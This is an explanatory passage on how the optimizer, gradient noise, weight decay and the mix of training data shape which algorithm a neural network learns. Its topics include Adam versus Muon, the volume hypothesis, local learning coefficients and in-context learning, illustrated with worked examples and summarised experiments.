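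Which matrix weight decay favours also depends on the network's depth. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) gives the penalty on a matrix in a linear network with L layers as the sum of its singular values (the factors by which it stretches different directions), each raised to the power 2/L. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2 at any depth, while one with 2.5 and 0 has a penalty of 2.5 with two layers and about 1.84 with three. Weight decay therefore favours the first matrix in a two-layer network and the second in a three-layer network.

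Even whether the penalty includes bias terms, the constants added to each neuron's input, can change what a model learns. *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* (2023) proves that, for functions of one variable, penalising the biases favours functions that a few neurons can represent. This preference largely disappears if the penalty excludes them. These results make it less surprising that weight decay favoured different parentheses rules in two-layer and three-layer transformers.

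### Selection or speed?

A penalty determines which of two solutions a network learns if the network would have kept the other solution without it. If the network would have switched anyway, the penalty only makes the switch happen sooner. In the two-weight example, weight decay determines the solution, because the network stays at (3.4, 0.8) forever without it. Any small positive λ brings the weights close to (1, 2), and the exact value of λ mainly affects how long that takes.

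For modular addition with enough data, much of the evidence suggests that weight decay affects how soon networks grok. Some grok without it, and stronger decay makes others grok sooner. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023) suggests that other biases that act late in training can replace weight decay, though perhaps with a less abrupt transition. One example is gradient descent's tendency to widen the gap between the right answer's logit and the rest.

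A network that seems stuck may not have reached a lasting solution. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports runs without weight decay in which generalization began and then stopped. The computer's limited precision caused rounding errors in the softmax, the operation that turns logits into probabilities. These errors made the gradients from many examples exactly zero, so the memorized solution lasted.

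The task of applying two instructions in a row provides better evidence of selection. Ali trained transformers for 20,000 steps and applied weight decay during only 5,000 of them, at four times the usual strength so that the total stayed the same:

| Steps with weight decay | Average accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 0 to 5,000 | 15% |
| 400 to 5,400 | 93% |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 93% |
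| 15,000 to 20,000 | 74% |
| All 20,000, at the usual strength | 91% |

Ali argues that very early decay shrinks the beginnings of both solutions equally, so it has no lasting effect until memorization has pulled ahead. This doesn't fully explain the table, because the windows starting at steps 0 and 400 share 4,600 steps, yet only the later one worked. Either decay in the first 400 steps does harm, or decay in the 400 steps after step 5,000 is unusually important. Each average covers only three or four seeds. Ali also found no comparable window for grokking on modular arithmetic, where models generalized five times faster with well-tuned constant decay than with decay applied for a limited time.

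The networks without weight decay might also have learned to compose the instructions with more training. Networks whose decay stopped at step 10,000 were still composing them 10,000 steps later, so weight decay isn't necessary to maintain that solution.

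## The optimizer and gradient noise

Two training runs with the same loss, penalty and starting weights can end at different solutions if they use different optimizers, because each optimizer turns the same gradient into a different step.

### Three steps from one gradient

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples and subtracts a multiple of it from the weights. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v). It changes the weight by −η·m/√v, where η is the learning rate. On the first step, m/√v is the gradient's sign, so every weight moves the same distance. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It splits the averaged gradient into its singular directions, each of which links one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs, and gives every direction the same strength.

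In the two-weight example, where w1 + 2·w2 must equal 5, the gradient at (0, 0) is (−5, −10). With η = 0.1, and with steps that shrink toward the end of training, the three rules give:

| Optimizer | First step | Solution reached | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.5, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Adam | (0.1, 0.1) | (1.67, 1.67) | 1.67 |
| Muon | (0.045, 0.089) | (1, 2) | 1 |

The second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, but Adam divides each gradient by √v, which is also twice as large for the second weight, so both weights move equally at every step. Adam ends at the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. The loss is zero in all three cases.

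Muon only changes the length of the step here, because a single row of weights has one singular direction. A network with two inputs and two outputs has a 2×2 matrix of weights. Suppose its gradient, signs aside, has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The strong direction (strength 3) responds to the sum of the inputs, and the weak direction (strength 1) responds to their difference. Gradient descent keeps the 3:1 ratio between the two directions. Adam's first step turns every entry into 1, which leaves only the strong direction. Muon's step has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contain both directions equally.

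*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the optimizer continuously from SGD to Adam by replacing Adam's √v with v raised to a power p. Setting p = 0 gives SGD with momentum (a running average of gradients), and p = ½ gives Adam. In the two-weight example, p = ¼ leads to (1.31, 1.85). When networks were compared at equal training loss, to control for training progress, the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared, but p still changed how the updates were spread over the weights.

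### Designing an optimizer for its solution

Pascanu and colleagues argue that an architecture determines which functions a network can represent, while the optimizer helps determine which of them training can reach. One of their examples is an optimizer for sparse solutions that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size, so weights near zero hardly move unless reducing the loss requires it. In the two-weight example, when the power is one and the weights start at (0.01, 0.01), training ends near (0.16, 2.42). The earlier run that trained the square roots of the weights ended at the same point, because the two methods follow the same path.

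Pascanu and colleagues ask why anyone would change the optimizer if rewriting the weights has the same effect. They answer that one route may be easier than the other, and that someone fine-tuning a large pretrained model can change its optimizer but usually not its architecture.

Pascanu and colleagues' other example uses Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradient of another. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and their activations occupied fewer dimensions. They liken both examples to thought experiments, and neither tests which of several named algorithms a network learns.

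### One feature at a time, or all at once

Some of the clearest theory concerns the order in which a network learns features. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, give the equations for a two-layer linear network. If θ is the strength a feature has reached and λ is its target strength, then, up to a rescaling of time,

gradient descent: dθ/dt = θ·(λ − θ)

Muon with all examples in every batch: dθ/dt = √θ, until θ reaches λ.

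In an example with two features, a strong one with λ = 4 and a weak one with λ = 1, both start at 0.01. Under gradient descent, the weak feature is at 4% of its target when the strong one is halfway to its own. Under Muon, they grow at the same rate, so the weak feature reaches its target when the strong one is a quarter of the way.

In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show that the choice of optimizer can change the final solution. They built a linear network with seven input sources, seven output destinations and a shared middle layer. Each source has its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and destination. The network can translate all the sources into one common code, which works for every pairing, or it can memorize the 14 pairings. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon without momentum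 both fitted the training data perfectly, but only the SGD network was right on the other pairings.

The weights are consistent with the behaviour: the SGD network's middle layer used about four dimensions, as many as the task needs, while the Muon network's used considerably more. This is good evidence that the two networks learned different mechanisms at equal training loss, though neither had nonlinear steps.

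A two-layer transformer gave a similar result with the full version of Muon. It learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With SGD, it handled the unseen step −2 almost as well as the trained step 2, but with Muon it did poorly on −2. The SGD network relied mostly on one attention head, while the Muon network used its two heads more equally.

### When the simple feature is a shortcut

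A preference for strong, simple features does harm if those features are misleading. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on clusters of points that are best separated by a bent boundary. Under gradient descent, all the neurons lined up with one input feature, which gives a straight boundary, while under Adam they pointed in three directions and the boundary bent. Vasudeva and colleagues prove this difference between gradient descent and a version of Adam without running averages.

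They then trained networks on images of digits with a coloured patch in the corner, red for zeros and green for ones and twos. When they swapped the colours at test time, accuracy was 66.6% with SGD and 86% with Adam. The SGD network's predictions also matched those of a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network.

A harder test used images with a digit above a vehicle. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. The researchers measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of digit and vehicle:

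| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so both networks still relied mainly on the digit. Retraining the last layer, a kind of probe, shows that both networks contained information about the vehicle and that Adam's contained more. Adam changed how much the network relied on each of two features that both networks had learned, which is a weaker result than a switch from one rule to another.

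The direction of the effect also depends on the data, so neither optimizer is safer against shortcuts in general. Dragutinović and colleagues marked each digit image with a single pixel whose position indicated the label. With a faint pixel, SGD networks relied on the digit more than Muon networks did. With a bright pixel, Muon networks relied on the digit more, presumably because the pixel had become the stronger feature.

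### Rare patterns and irrelevant inputs

Muon strengthens weak directions, so it might help with rare patterns. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon and Adam both do well on frequent classes and that Muon does better on rare ones.

Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, looked for the conditions behind such a lead. In their task the label is the product of two hidden signs, and the pair of inputs that carries those signs varies. One pair carries them in 60% of examples, another in 30% and a third in 10%. The network also receives a misleading cue and many irrelevant inputs. In a second set of runs, the researchers froze the weights from the random background inputs at their starting values. The network still received those inputs but couldn't adapt to them. Accuracy on the rarest pattern, averaged over three seeds,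 was:

| Training | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights trained | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Background weights frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

Freezing those weights removed Muon's lead over SGD, shrinking it by 12 to 13 points in every seed, although the pattern was as rare as before. The lead must therefore have depended on how the networks adapted to the background, rather than on Muon being generally better at learning rare patterns. Zhang and Liu don't identify the internal mechanism, and they infer what the networks learned from accuracy alone. They also tuned the learning rate separately for each condition, and freezing reduces the number of trainable weights.

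In another of their tasks, the choice of optimizer hardly mattered. On the hardest half of the examples, all 20 optimizer settings had chance-level accuracy, between 49.9% and 50.5%. Freezing the weights from irrelevant inputs raised accuracy to between 68% and 71% for the three main optimizers. Removing those inputs only at test time didn't help, so the damage had happened during training.

### Equal error, different forecasts

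In most of these experiments one optimizer did better on some test, but in *Same Error, Different Function* (Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues, 2026) the scores were nearly tied. The researchers trained four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon to forecast how much the prices of large American stocks would swing the next day. Of the 66 pairs among the 12 combinations of architecture and optimizer, 59 showed no statistically reliable difference in error.

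The forecasts themselves differed. The researchers gave each pair of optimizers the same starting weights and data order, then measured how far apart the forecasts were on 564,795 held-out observations. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the distance was 1.3 to 7.8 times the distance between repeated runs of either optimizer alone. The exception was the comparison between Adam and Muon on the transformer.

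Cortesi and colleagues also estimated how much each past day contributed to a forecast. In one recurrent architecture, networks trained with Adam relied mostly on recent days, while those trained with Muon gave more weight to a band of older days. All of this evidence comes from inputs and outputs. It shows that the choice of optimizer affects which of several functions with similar error a network learns, but these functions differ by degree, and nobody had named two candidate algorithms in advance.

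### What noise adds

Random batches make each gradient noisy. With SGD, the noise cancels on average, so the expected step still follows the true gradient. With an optimizer that uses only the gradient's sign, noise changes the expected step. Suppose two weights have true gradients of 0.1 and 0.2. Without noise, both signs are +1, so the two weights take equal steps. If each gradient carries random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the signs are positive 54% and 58% of the time, and they average 0.08 and 0.16, which is about the same 1:2 ratio as the true gradients.

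Jacobs and Burkholz prove that noise has a similar effect on Muon, under simplifying assumptions about the form of the noise. Small batches make the expected update roughly proportional to the gradient, and the model again learns strong features first. They tested the sign-based version on a 20-layer diagonal network whose true solution had only five nonzero coefficients. Full-batch training fitted the data with a dense solution, while training with small batches or artificial noise found the sparse one.

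Evidence from larger networks is much weaker. In a language model with 162 million weights, quadrupling the batch size raised the effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions the weights use) by only 0.6%. Noise also doesn't always restore the simple solution, since the network trained with simplified Muon memorized pairings even though it was trained on random batches.

### The case that the optimizer matters little

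The volume hypothesis is a possible explanation of why networks generalize well that doesn't depend on the optimizer. According to this hypothesis, among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up far more space than those that don't. If so, training would find a good solution for the same reason that picking at random from the settings that fit the data would.

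A counting argument that doesn't involve the optimizer supports this idea. Suppose that one random weight setting in a million computes the target function. A setting that would be wrong on at least 10% of new inputs has at most a 0.9²⁰⁰ chance of fitting 200 random training examples, which is about 7 in 10 billion. Among the settings that fit, those that compute the target function therefore outnumber these bad ones by more than 1,000 to 1 on average.

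The argument works only if the target function takes up a reasonable share of the weight space, which is plausible for simple functions in large networks. If a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can have any value, so one small network corresponds to a huge number of settings of a larger one. Madhow and Wang (2026) turn this into a theorem for ReLU networks with continuous weights in *Deep lifts*. If a network of width w and depth d matches the target, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate on new inputs of at most about w·d·W·D/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. For w = 10, d = 2, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the numerator is 200,000, compared with about 9 million weights in the large network. A version of the theorem holds even if some training labels are wrong.

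*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) recounts two other lines of support. In 2021 Mingard and colleagues argued that SGD acts approximately as a Bayesian sampler, which draws weights at random and keeps only those that fit the training data. The probability of getting a function is then its share of the volume of weights that fit. Their argument relies on strong assumptions, such as infinitely wide networks. In 2022 Geiping and colleagues showed that training without random batches can perform about as well as SGD if it includes an explicit penalty. This suggests that gradient noise isn't necessary, but their training still used gradient descent.

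### Drawing weights at random

Chiang and colleagues, who proposed the volume hypothesis, tested it by drawing random weights until the network fitted its training data, and found that the resulting networks also did well on new data. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that this result holds with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to have no preference for simple functions. By that account, the randomly drawn networks do well on new data because of their architecture.

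In 2024, Peleg and Hein tried to separate the architecture's contribution from the optimizer's. According to Pakman and colleagues, Peleg and Hein also guessed weights until the network fitted the training data, using two classes and at most 32 examples. The guessed networks generalized worse than those trained with SGD, and making networks wider helped SGD but not guessing. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier positive result to choices of initialization and loss normalization. But a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, with much more training data, found that typical solutions often did at least as well as those found by SGD.

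Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. Guessing takes far too long with hundreds of examples, so they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The amount of avoidance needed to visit every combination equally shows how many weight settings each one contains. For their basic network on handwritten digits, test accuracy was:

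| Training examples | Typical random solution | Trained on all examples at once | Trained on small batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Across three networks and two datasets, training beat random solutions by 17 to 30 points with 30 examples and by 5 to 14 points with 600. The gap may have narrowed partly because there were fewer errors left to avoid. On handwritten digits, the basic network's random solution made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing images, however, that ratio fell as the number of examples grew. The networks' weights could only be +1 or −1, so it is uncertain how far the trend extends to ordinary networks.

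### What the dispute leaves open

These tests compare average accuracy on new data similar to the training data, and two different algorithms can score equally well on it. If both always give the right answer, as sorting and counting do, both belong to the large volume of good solutions, and the hypothesis gives no reason to expect one over the other.

The same problem arises when two rules disagree only on inputs that training left out. Suppose one in a million random settings computes rule A, one in 10 million computes rule B, and both rules fit every possible training example. A random draw then gives A ten times as often as B. Collecting more examples of the same kind never changes that ratio, because in the counting argument, examples eliminate only settings that make errors on familiar inputs, and neither rule makes any.

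Volume could still explain base rates. (The local learning coefficient, explained in a later section, measures a related kind of volume around a single solution.) If SGD were an exact Bayesian sampler, each algorithm would appear in proportion to its volume, and changing the optimizer could not affect which one a model learns. The experiment with 14 pairings is evidence against that extreme view, because two optimizers fitted the same data perfectly but learned different mechanisms. The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues are also evidence against it, because the algorithm those networks learned depended on the relative size of their starting weights.

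A direct test would estimate the volume of parameter space that implements each named algorithm and compare it with the share of runs that learn that algorithm under each optimizer. The sampling experiments described here measured only accuracy. Until someone makes that comparison, a finding that random solutions generalize nearly as well as trained ones is weak evidence about whether the path of training affects which algorithm a model learns. Some arguments about alignment also depend on that question.

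## The mix of training data

Suppose two algorithms both label every training example correctly. Adding copies of some examples leaves both correct, but it can change which one the model is likely to learn, because the copies change how fast the average loss rises when the weights move slightly away from each solution.

Take two solutions, A and B, and two kinds of example, common and rare. Near A, moving a certain weight by δ adds δ² to the loss on common examples and nothing on rare ones. Near B, it adds δ² on rare examples and nothing on common ones. If rare examples make up a share p of the data, the average loss rises by (1 − p)·δ² near A and by p·δ² near B. The weight can move this far before the average loss reaches 0.01:

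| Share of rare examples | Room around A | Room around B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.11 |

Both solutions have zero loss in every row, but B has ten times as much room as A in the first row, and A has three times as much as B in the last. If ten weights each show the tenfold difference, the volumes differ by a factor of ten billion.

### The local learning coefficient and free energy

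Wang and Murfet turn this effect into a method for choosing training data, which they call patterning. They measure the room around a solution with the local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ. Let vol(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. Then

λ = −log₂[vol(ε/2)/vol(ε)], in the limit as ε approaches zero.

Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). If the loss rises as the square of a single weight, the volume is proportional to √ε and λ is 1/2. If it rises as the fourth power, λ is 1/4. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. A model with d weights has λ = d/2 if its loss rises quadratically in every direction. Neural networks can have a much lower λ because many changes to their weights cancel out or don't affect the loss.

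The LLC matters because of a result in Bayesian statistics. With n training examples, a Bayesian posterior gives each weight setting a probability proportional to its prior probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the region's total, so a lower free energy means a higher probability. For a region around a solution, the statistician Sumio Watanabe derived

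F ≈ n·L + λ·log n,

plus smaller terms. The second term appears because only settings within about 1/n of the solution's loss keep much probability, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ).

If two solutions have equal loss, the first term cancels. With an LLC gap of 2 and 10,000 examples, the odds in favour of the solution with the lower LLC are then e^(2·log 10,000) = 10,000², or 10⁸ to 1. A loss difference of only about 0.0018 per example would offset this advantage, because 10,000 × 0.0018 and 2·log 10,000 are both about 18. Since n grows faster than log n, more data of the same kind eventually favours the solution with lower loss, however complex it is.

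The formula describes Bayesian inference, and it is disputed how closely gradient descent follows it. Wang and Murfet treat the link as a hypothesis.

### Deriving the re-weighting rule

To use the formula for steering, researchers need to know which examples raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. A susceptibility measures how the average of some quantity φ over the posterior responds to a slight increase in the share of one example, x. Up to a constant factor,

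χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L),

where ℓₓ is the loss on x, L is the average loss on all the data, and Cov is the covariance over weight settings near the solution. The minus sign is there because giving x more weight makes settings with a high ℓₓ less probable. If φ tends to be high in those settings, its average falls. To estimate the covariance, Wang and Murfet sample nearby settings by running gradient descent with added noise.

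For φ they use the rise in loss above the solution's own level, whose average gives an estimate of the LLC. Each example then has two susceptibilities, one measured at each solution. For the Nested and Equal-Count rules of the parentheses task, these are χᴺ and χᴱ. To favour Nested, the researchers want a small change in the data, dh, that lowers Nested's LLC by a small amount t and raises Equal-Count's by t. Many changes would do this, and the smallest is

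dh = t·[(a + b)·χᴱ − (b + c)·χᴺ]/(ac − b²),

where a is the sum of the squares of χᴺ over all examples, c is the same for χᴱ, and b is the sum of their products. If a and c are equal, this simplifies to

dh = t·(χᴱ − χᴺ)/(a − b).

In words, the rule is to add examples in proportion to how much more they raise the LLC of the unwanted algorithm than that of the wanted one. With three made-up strings, a = c = 5 and b = 1:

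| String | χᴺ | χᴱ | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.5t |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.5t |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nested's LLC changes by 2 × (−0.5t) = −t and Equal-Count's by 2 × 0.5t = +t, as required. The third string affects both equally, so its weight stays the same.

### Patterning on parentheses

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 training strings in 30 of Li and colleagues' trained networks. They compared the averages for the three networks closest to Nested with those for the three closest to Equal-Count. Two kinds of false string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, are correct except for two extra closing parentheses at the end. They had high susceptibility at Nested solutions. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))()`, have two more of one symbol than of the other, and their running count is below zero at least as often as above it. They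 had high susceptibility at Equal-Count solutions.

The researchers generated more strings of each kind and trained 100 new networks on each data set. As before, an out-of-distribution accuracy of 1 means Nested and 0 means Equal-Count:

| Data set | Change to the 200,000 training strings | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| Almost Nested | Removed 36,600 false strings and added two copies each of 18,300 almost nested ones | 0.004 |
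| Almost Equal | Removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 almost equal ones | 0.497 |

Both rules label all the added strings false, so the training data still didn't distinguish between them after either change. The first change eliminated Nested solutions. The second had a weaker effect, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the scores were as spread out as their averages allow, the difference would be about 2.7 standard errors. That figure treats the networks as independent, although they combine only ten initializations with ten shuffles. An average of 0.497 doesn't mean that half the networks learned Nested, because many networks on this task have intermediate scores.

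The second change worked for a different reason from the one predicted. Wang and Murfet estimated the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on all three data sets. On Almost Nested, the LLC rose substantially at Nested solutions and hardly changed at Equal-Count ones, as intended. Almost Equal was meant to raise the LLC at Equal-Count solutions, but the LLC fell everywhere, and it fell most at Nested solutions. The gap still moved in Nested's favour, because the added strings made Nested easier instead of making Equal-Count harder. Wang and Murfet suggest that the linear rule broke down because it describes tiny changes to the data, and this one removed a third of the training set. They attribute Almost Equal's weaker effect to how common almost equal strings already were. About 3,700 in every 100,000 random strings are almost equal, and only about 500 are almost nested.

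In the example with solutions A and B, the weight contributes 1/2 to the LLC at both solutions for any p between 0 and 1, because changing p multiplies the room by a constant but doesn't change how fast the room shrinks as the tolerance falls. The same is true of any solution that fits every example exactly, provided the new mix doesn't drop any kind of example. The measured shifts therefore probably reflect the room at a realistic tolerance, which the estimate also captures, rather than the limit in the definition.

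Patterning also requires trained models that use each algorithm, because susceptibilities can't be measured at a solution that no run has reached. Wang and Murfet used the out-of-distribution strings to find these models. A comparison with hand-picked strings would show how much the susceptibility measurements add.

### Promoting or suppressing a circuit

Wang and Murfet's other main experiment targets only the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. This circuit continues repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared and "the" appears again, the circuit finds the earlier "the" and raises the probability of "cat".

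The researchers measured the susceptibility of all 16 heads to each token in a large sample of text. The second principal component of these measurements distinguishes tokens that continue a repeated phrase from other tokens, such as word endings. The researchers then multiplied the loss on the most strongly repeated tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each multiplier. Induction heads almost never formed with a multiplier of 0, and they formed earlier with 2 or 4 than with 1, which leaves the loss unchanged. The models with a multiplier of 4 often had three induction heads, while those with a multiplier of 1 had one or two.

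This experiment changed the task. A multiplier of 0 removes most of the reward for continuing repeated text, so the circuit's failure to form is unsurprising. Those models also predicted the original text worst. The higher multipliers are a better test, but they changed when and how strongly the circuit formed rather than selecting between two equally good circuits. Suppressing the circuit also altered the model's responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets. The measurements took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

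Research on measuring susceptibilities is more advanced than research on steering with them. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) sorted 780,000 tokens by their susceptibilities in a model with 14 million weights and found 510 interpretable clusters, such as sentence openings and exponents in formulas. Half the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, a different method for finding meaningful patterns in activations. The clusters remained coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies susceptibilities to removing biases from reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

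### Using the prompt or recalling from the weights

The mix of data also affects whether a transformer answers from examples in its prompt (in-context learning) or from associations it stored during training (in-weights learning). In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had eight labeled images, followed by a final image for the network to label. In "bursty" sequences, three of the eight images showed the same character as the final image, and another three shared a different character, so that copying the most common label would not work. Because every character kept the same label throughout training, a network could solve a bursty sequence either by matching the final image to the earlier ones or by using the label it had stored during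 training.

To test in-context learning, Chan and colleagues used new characters with randomly assigned labels. To test in-weights learning, they used familiar characters that did not appear earlier in the sequence. Four changes to the data strengthened in-context learning:

| Change | Effect on the two strategies |
|---|---|
| A larger share of bursty sequences | Fewer sequences require recall |
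| More characters, from 100 to 1,600 and then 12,800 | Recall has more to store |
| More variation between images of the same character | Recall still works but is harder to learn |
| Several possible labels per character, with one used throughout each sequence | Recall can't determine the label |

The second and third changes come closest to selecting between tied solutions, because each strategy can still solve the same share of sequences as before. The first and last changes alter the task. In a sequence that isn't bursty, the last character has usually not appeared before, so only recall works. With several labels per character, only the context shows which one applies. Scoring each strategy on the new data shows whether a change breaks the tie. If one strategy now makes more errors, the pressure to lower the loss can explain the result without any inductive bias.

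*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a cleaner pair of conditions, with the same architecture and optimizer in both. In one, every sequence is bursty and every label is fixed, so both strategies always work. In the other, the labels 0 and 1 are reassigned at random in each sequence, so only the context helps.

In Chan and colleagues' first experiments, stronger in-context learning came with weaker in-weights learning, but networks learned both when some characters were much more common than others. The researchers set each character's frequency proportional to 1/x^α, where x is its frequency rank. With α = 0, all characters were equally common, and networks learned to use the context but memorized nothing. With α = 1, which is close to the distribution of words in natural languages, the most common of 12,800 characters made up about 10%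 of the data, compared with 0.008% at α = 0. These networks memorized the ten most common characters and still used the context for new ones, but they never memorized the rare ones.

Two later papers refine the idea of burstiness. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) splits it into frequency (how often the first word of an earlier pair returns) and reliability (how often the same second word follows it). Making data burstier in Chan and colleagues' sense raises both. *Contrast Matters* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no distinction with degrees of similarity between the examples and the question. It reports that the examples also need to differ from one another, or the model may copy their labels.

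### How many tasks are enough?

In the character experiments, recall stores labels. A network can also memorize whole tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on sequences of up to 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight numbers and y = w·x plus noise. The hidden vector w, which defines the task, stays the same within a sequence. In training it always came from a fixed set of M vectors. Two strategies can predict the next y:

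- The memorizing strategy, called dMMSE, averages the M stored vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the pairs seen so far.
- Ridge regression estimates w from the pairs alone, as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs and σ² is the variance of the noise.

For example, suppose x is a single number, the training slopes are −1 and 2, and σ² is 0.25. The prompt contains four pairs, each with x = 1 and y = 0.9. The slope 2 fits these pairs badly, but −1 fits far worse, so the memorizing strategy gives a slope of almost exactly 2. Ridge regression gives 3.6/4.25, or about 0.85.

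With up to about 64 tasks, the networks matched the memorizing strategy and did poorly on new tasks. With more tasks, they moved toward ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also gave the networks more sequences without adding tasks. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), this made the networks more like the memorizing strategy. Above it, they became more like ridge regression, even though each task appeared more often. In smaller networks the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹², and training four times as long did not move it. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold but made predictions worse.

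For any finite number of tasks M, the memorizing strategy has the lowest possible training loss, so networks above the threshold learned ridge regression even though its loss was higher. Adding tasks shrinks this difference in loss and increases how much the memorizing strategy must store, so it changes both terms of the free energy.

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation by estimating LLCs in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their two-layer transformers memorized the training tasks when there were up to 128 of them and approximated ridge regression when there were 362 or more. As predicted, the memorizing solution's LLC rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression. But it stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks only approximated the memorizing strategy.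 The free-energy formula also implies that enough training should always favour the memorizing solution, but the networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed with ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues suggest that limited capacity or too little training may explain this, but they reach no firm conclusion.

### Trading loss against complexity

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, distinguish four algorithms that a network can use to predict sequences from Markov chains. These are random processes, here with ten states, in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network can retrieve the most similar chains from training or infer the probabilities from the sequence alone, and either method can use counts of single states or of pairs of consecutive states.

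To identify the algorithm, the researchers shuffled the sequence, which destroys information about pairs of states but not about single states, and checked whether predictions for new chains leaned toward the training chains. Networks trained on few chains relied on retrieval, while those trained on many chains for long enough inferred the probabilities from pairs. The networks' neurons provide some further evidence, since the researchers could reconstruct the training chains from them when a network used retrieval but not when it inferred from pairs.

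The number of chains needed for inference from pairs depends on the model and the task. Making the embeddings four times as wide raised that number by a factor of 16. With two states instead of ten, chains were so easy to memorize that inference from pairs almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A data mix that favours inference in a small model may therefore favour memorization in a larger one.

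Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, propose a formula for which strategy a network will use. After N training steps on D tasks, the logarithm of the odds for memorizing over generalizing is

η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL(D) − ΔK(D).

ΔL is the generalizing strategy's extra training loss, and ΔK is the memorizing strategy's extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate complexity by compressing the code and data each strategy needs, then raising the compressed size to a power β. They set the constants α, β and γ by fitting the formula to the outputs of trained networks. The formula resembles the free energy formula, but it uses the complexity of the algorithm itself instead of the LLC, which measures the complexity of the network's solution.

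Early in training, the complexity term dominates and favours the generalizing strategy. The loss term grows with N and can eventually overtake it. With illustrative values of α = 0.5, γ = 1, ΔK = 100 and ΔL = 0.1, the two terms balance when √N = 1,000, at a million steps. If more tasks double ΔK and halve ΔL, the terms balance at 16 million steps. Adding tasks can therefore delay memorization far beyond the end of training.

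The formula closely predicted the outputs of networks trained on regression, classification and an urn-drawing task, including for combinations of N and D that Wurgaft and colleagues had left out of the fit. In regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average. Wider networks had a smaller fitted β, so complexity counted for less and they memorized more. Researchers have to refit the constants for each kind of task and network, so they can't use the formula to choose a data mix without first training a few models. The formula also doesn't identify the computation that produces the outputs it predicts.

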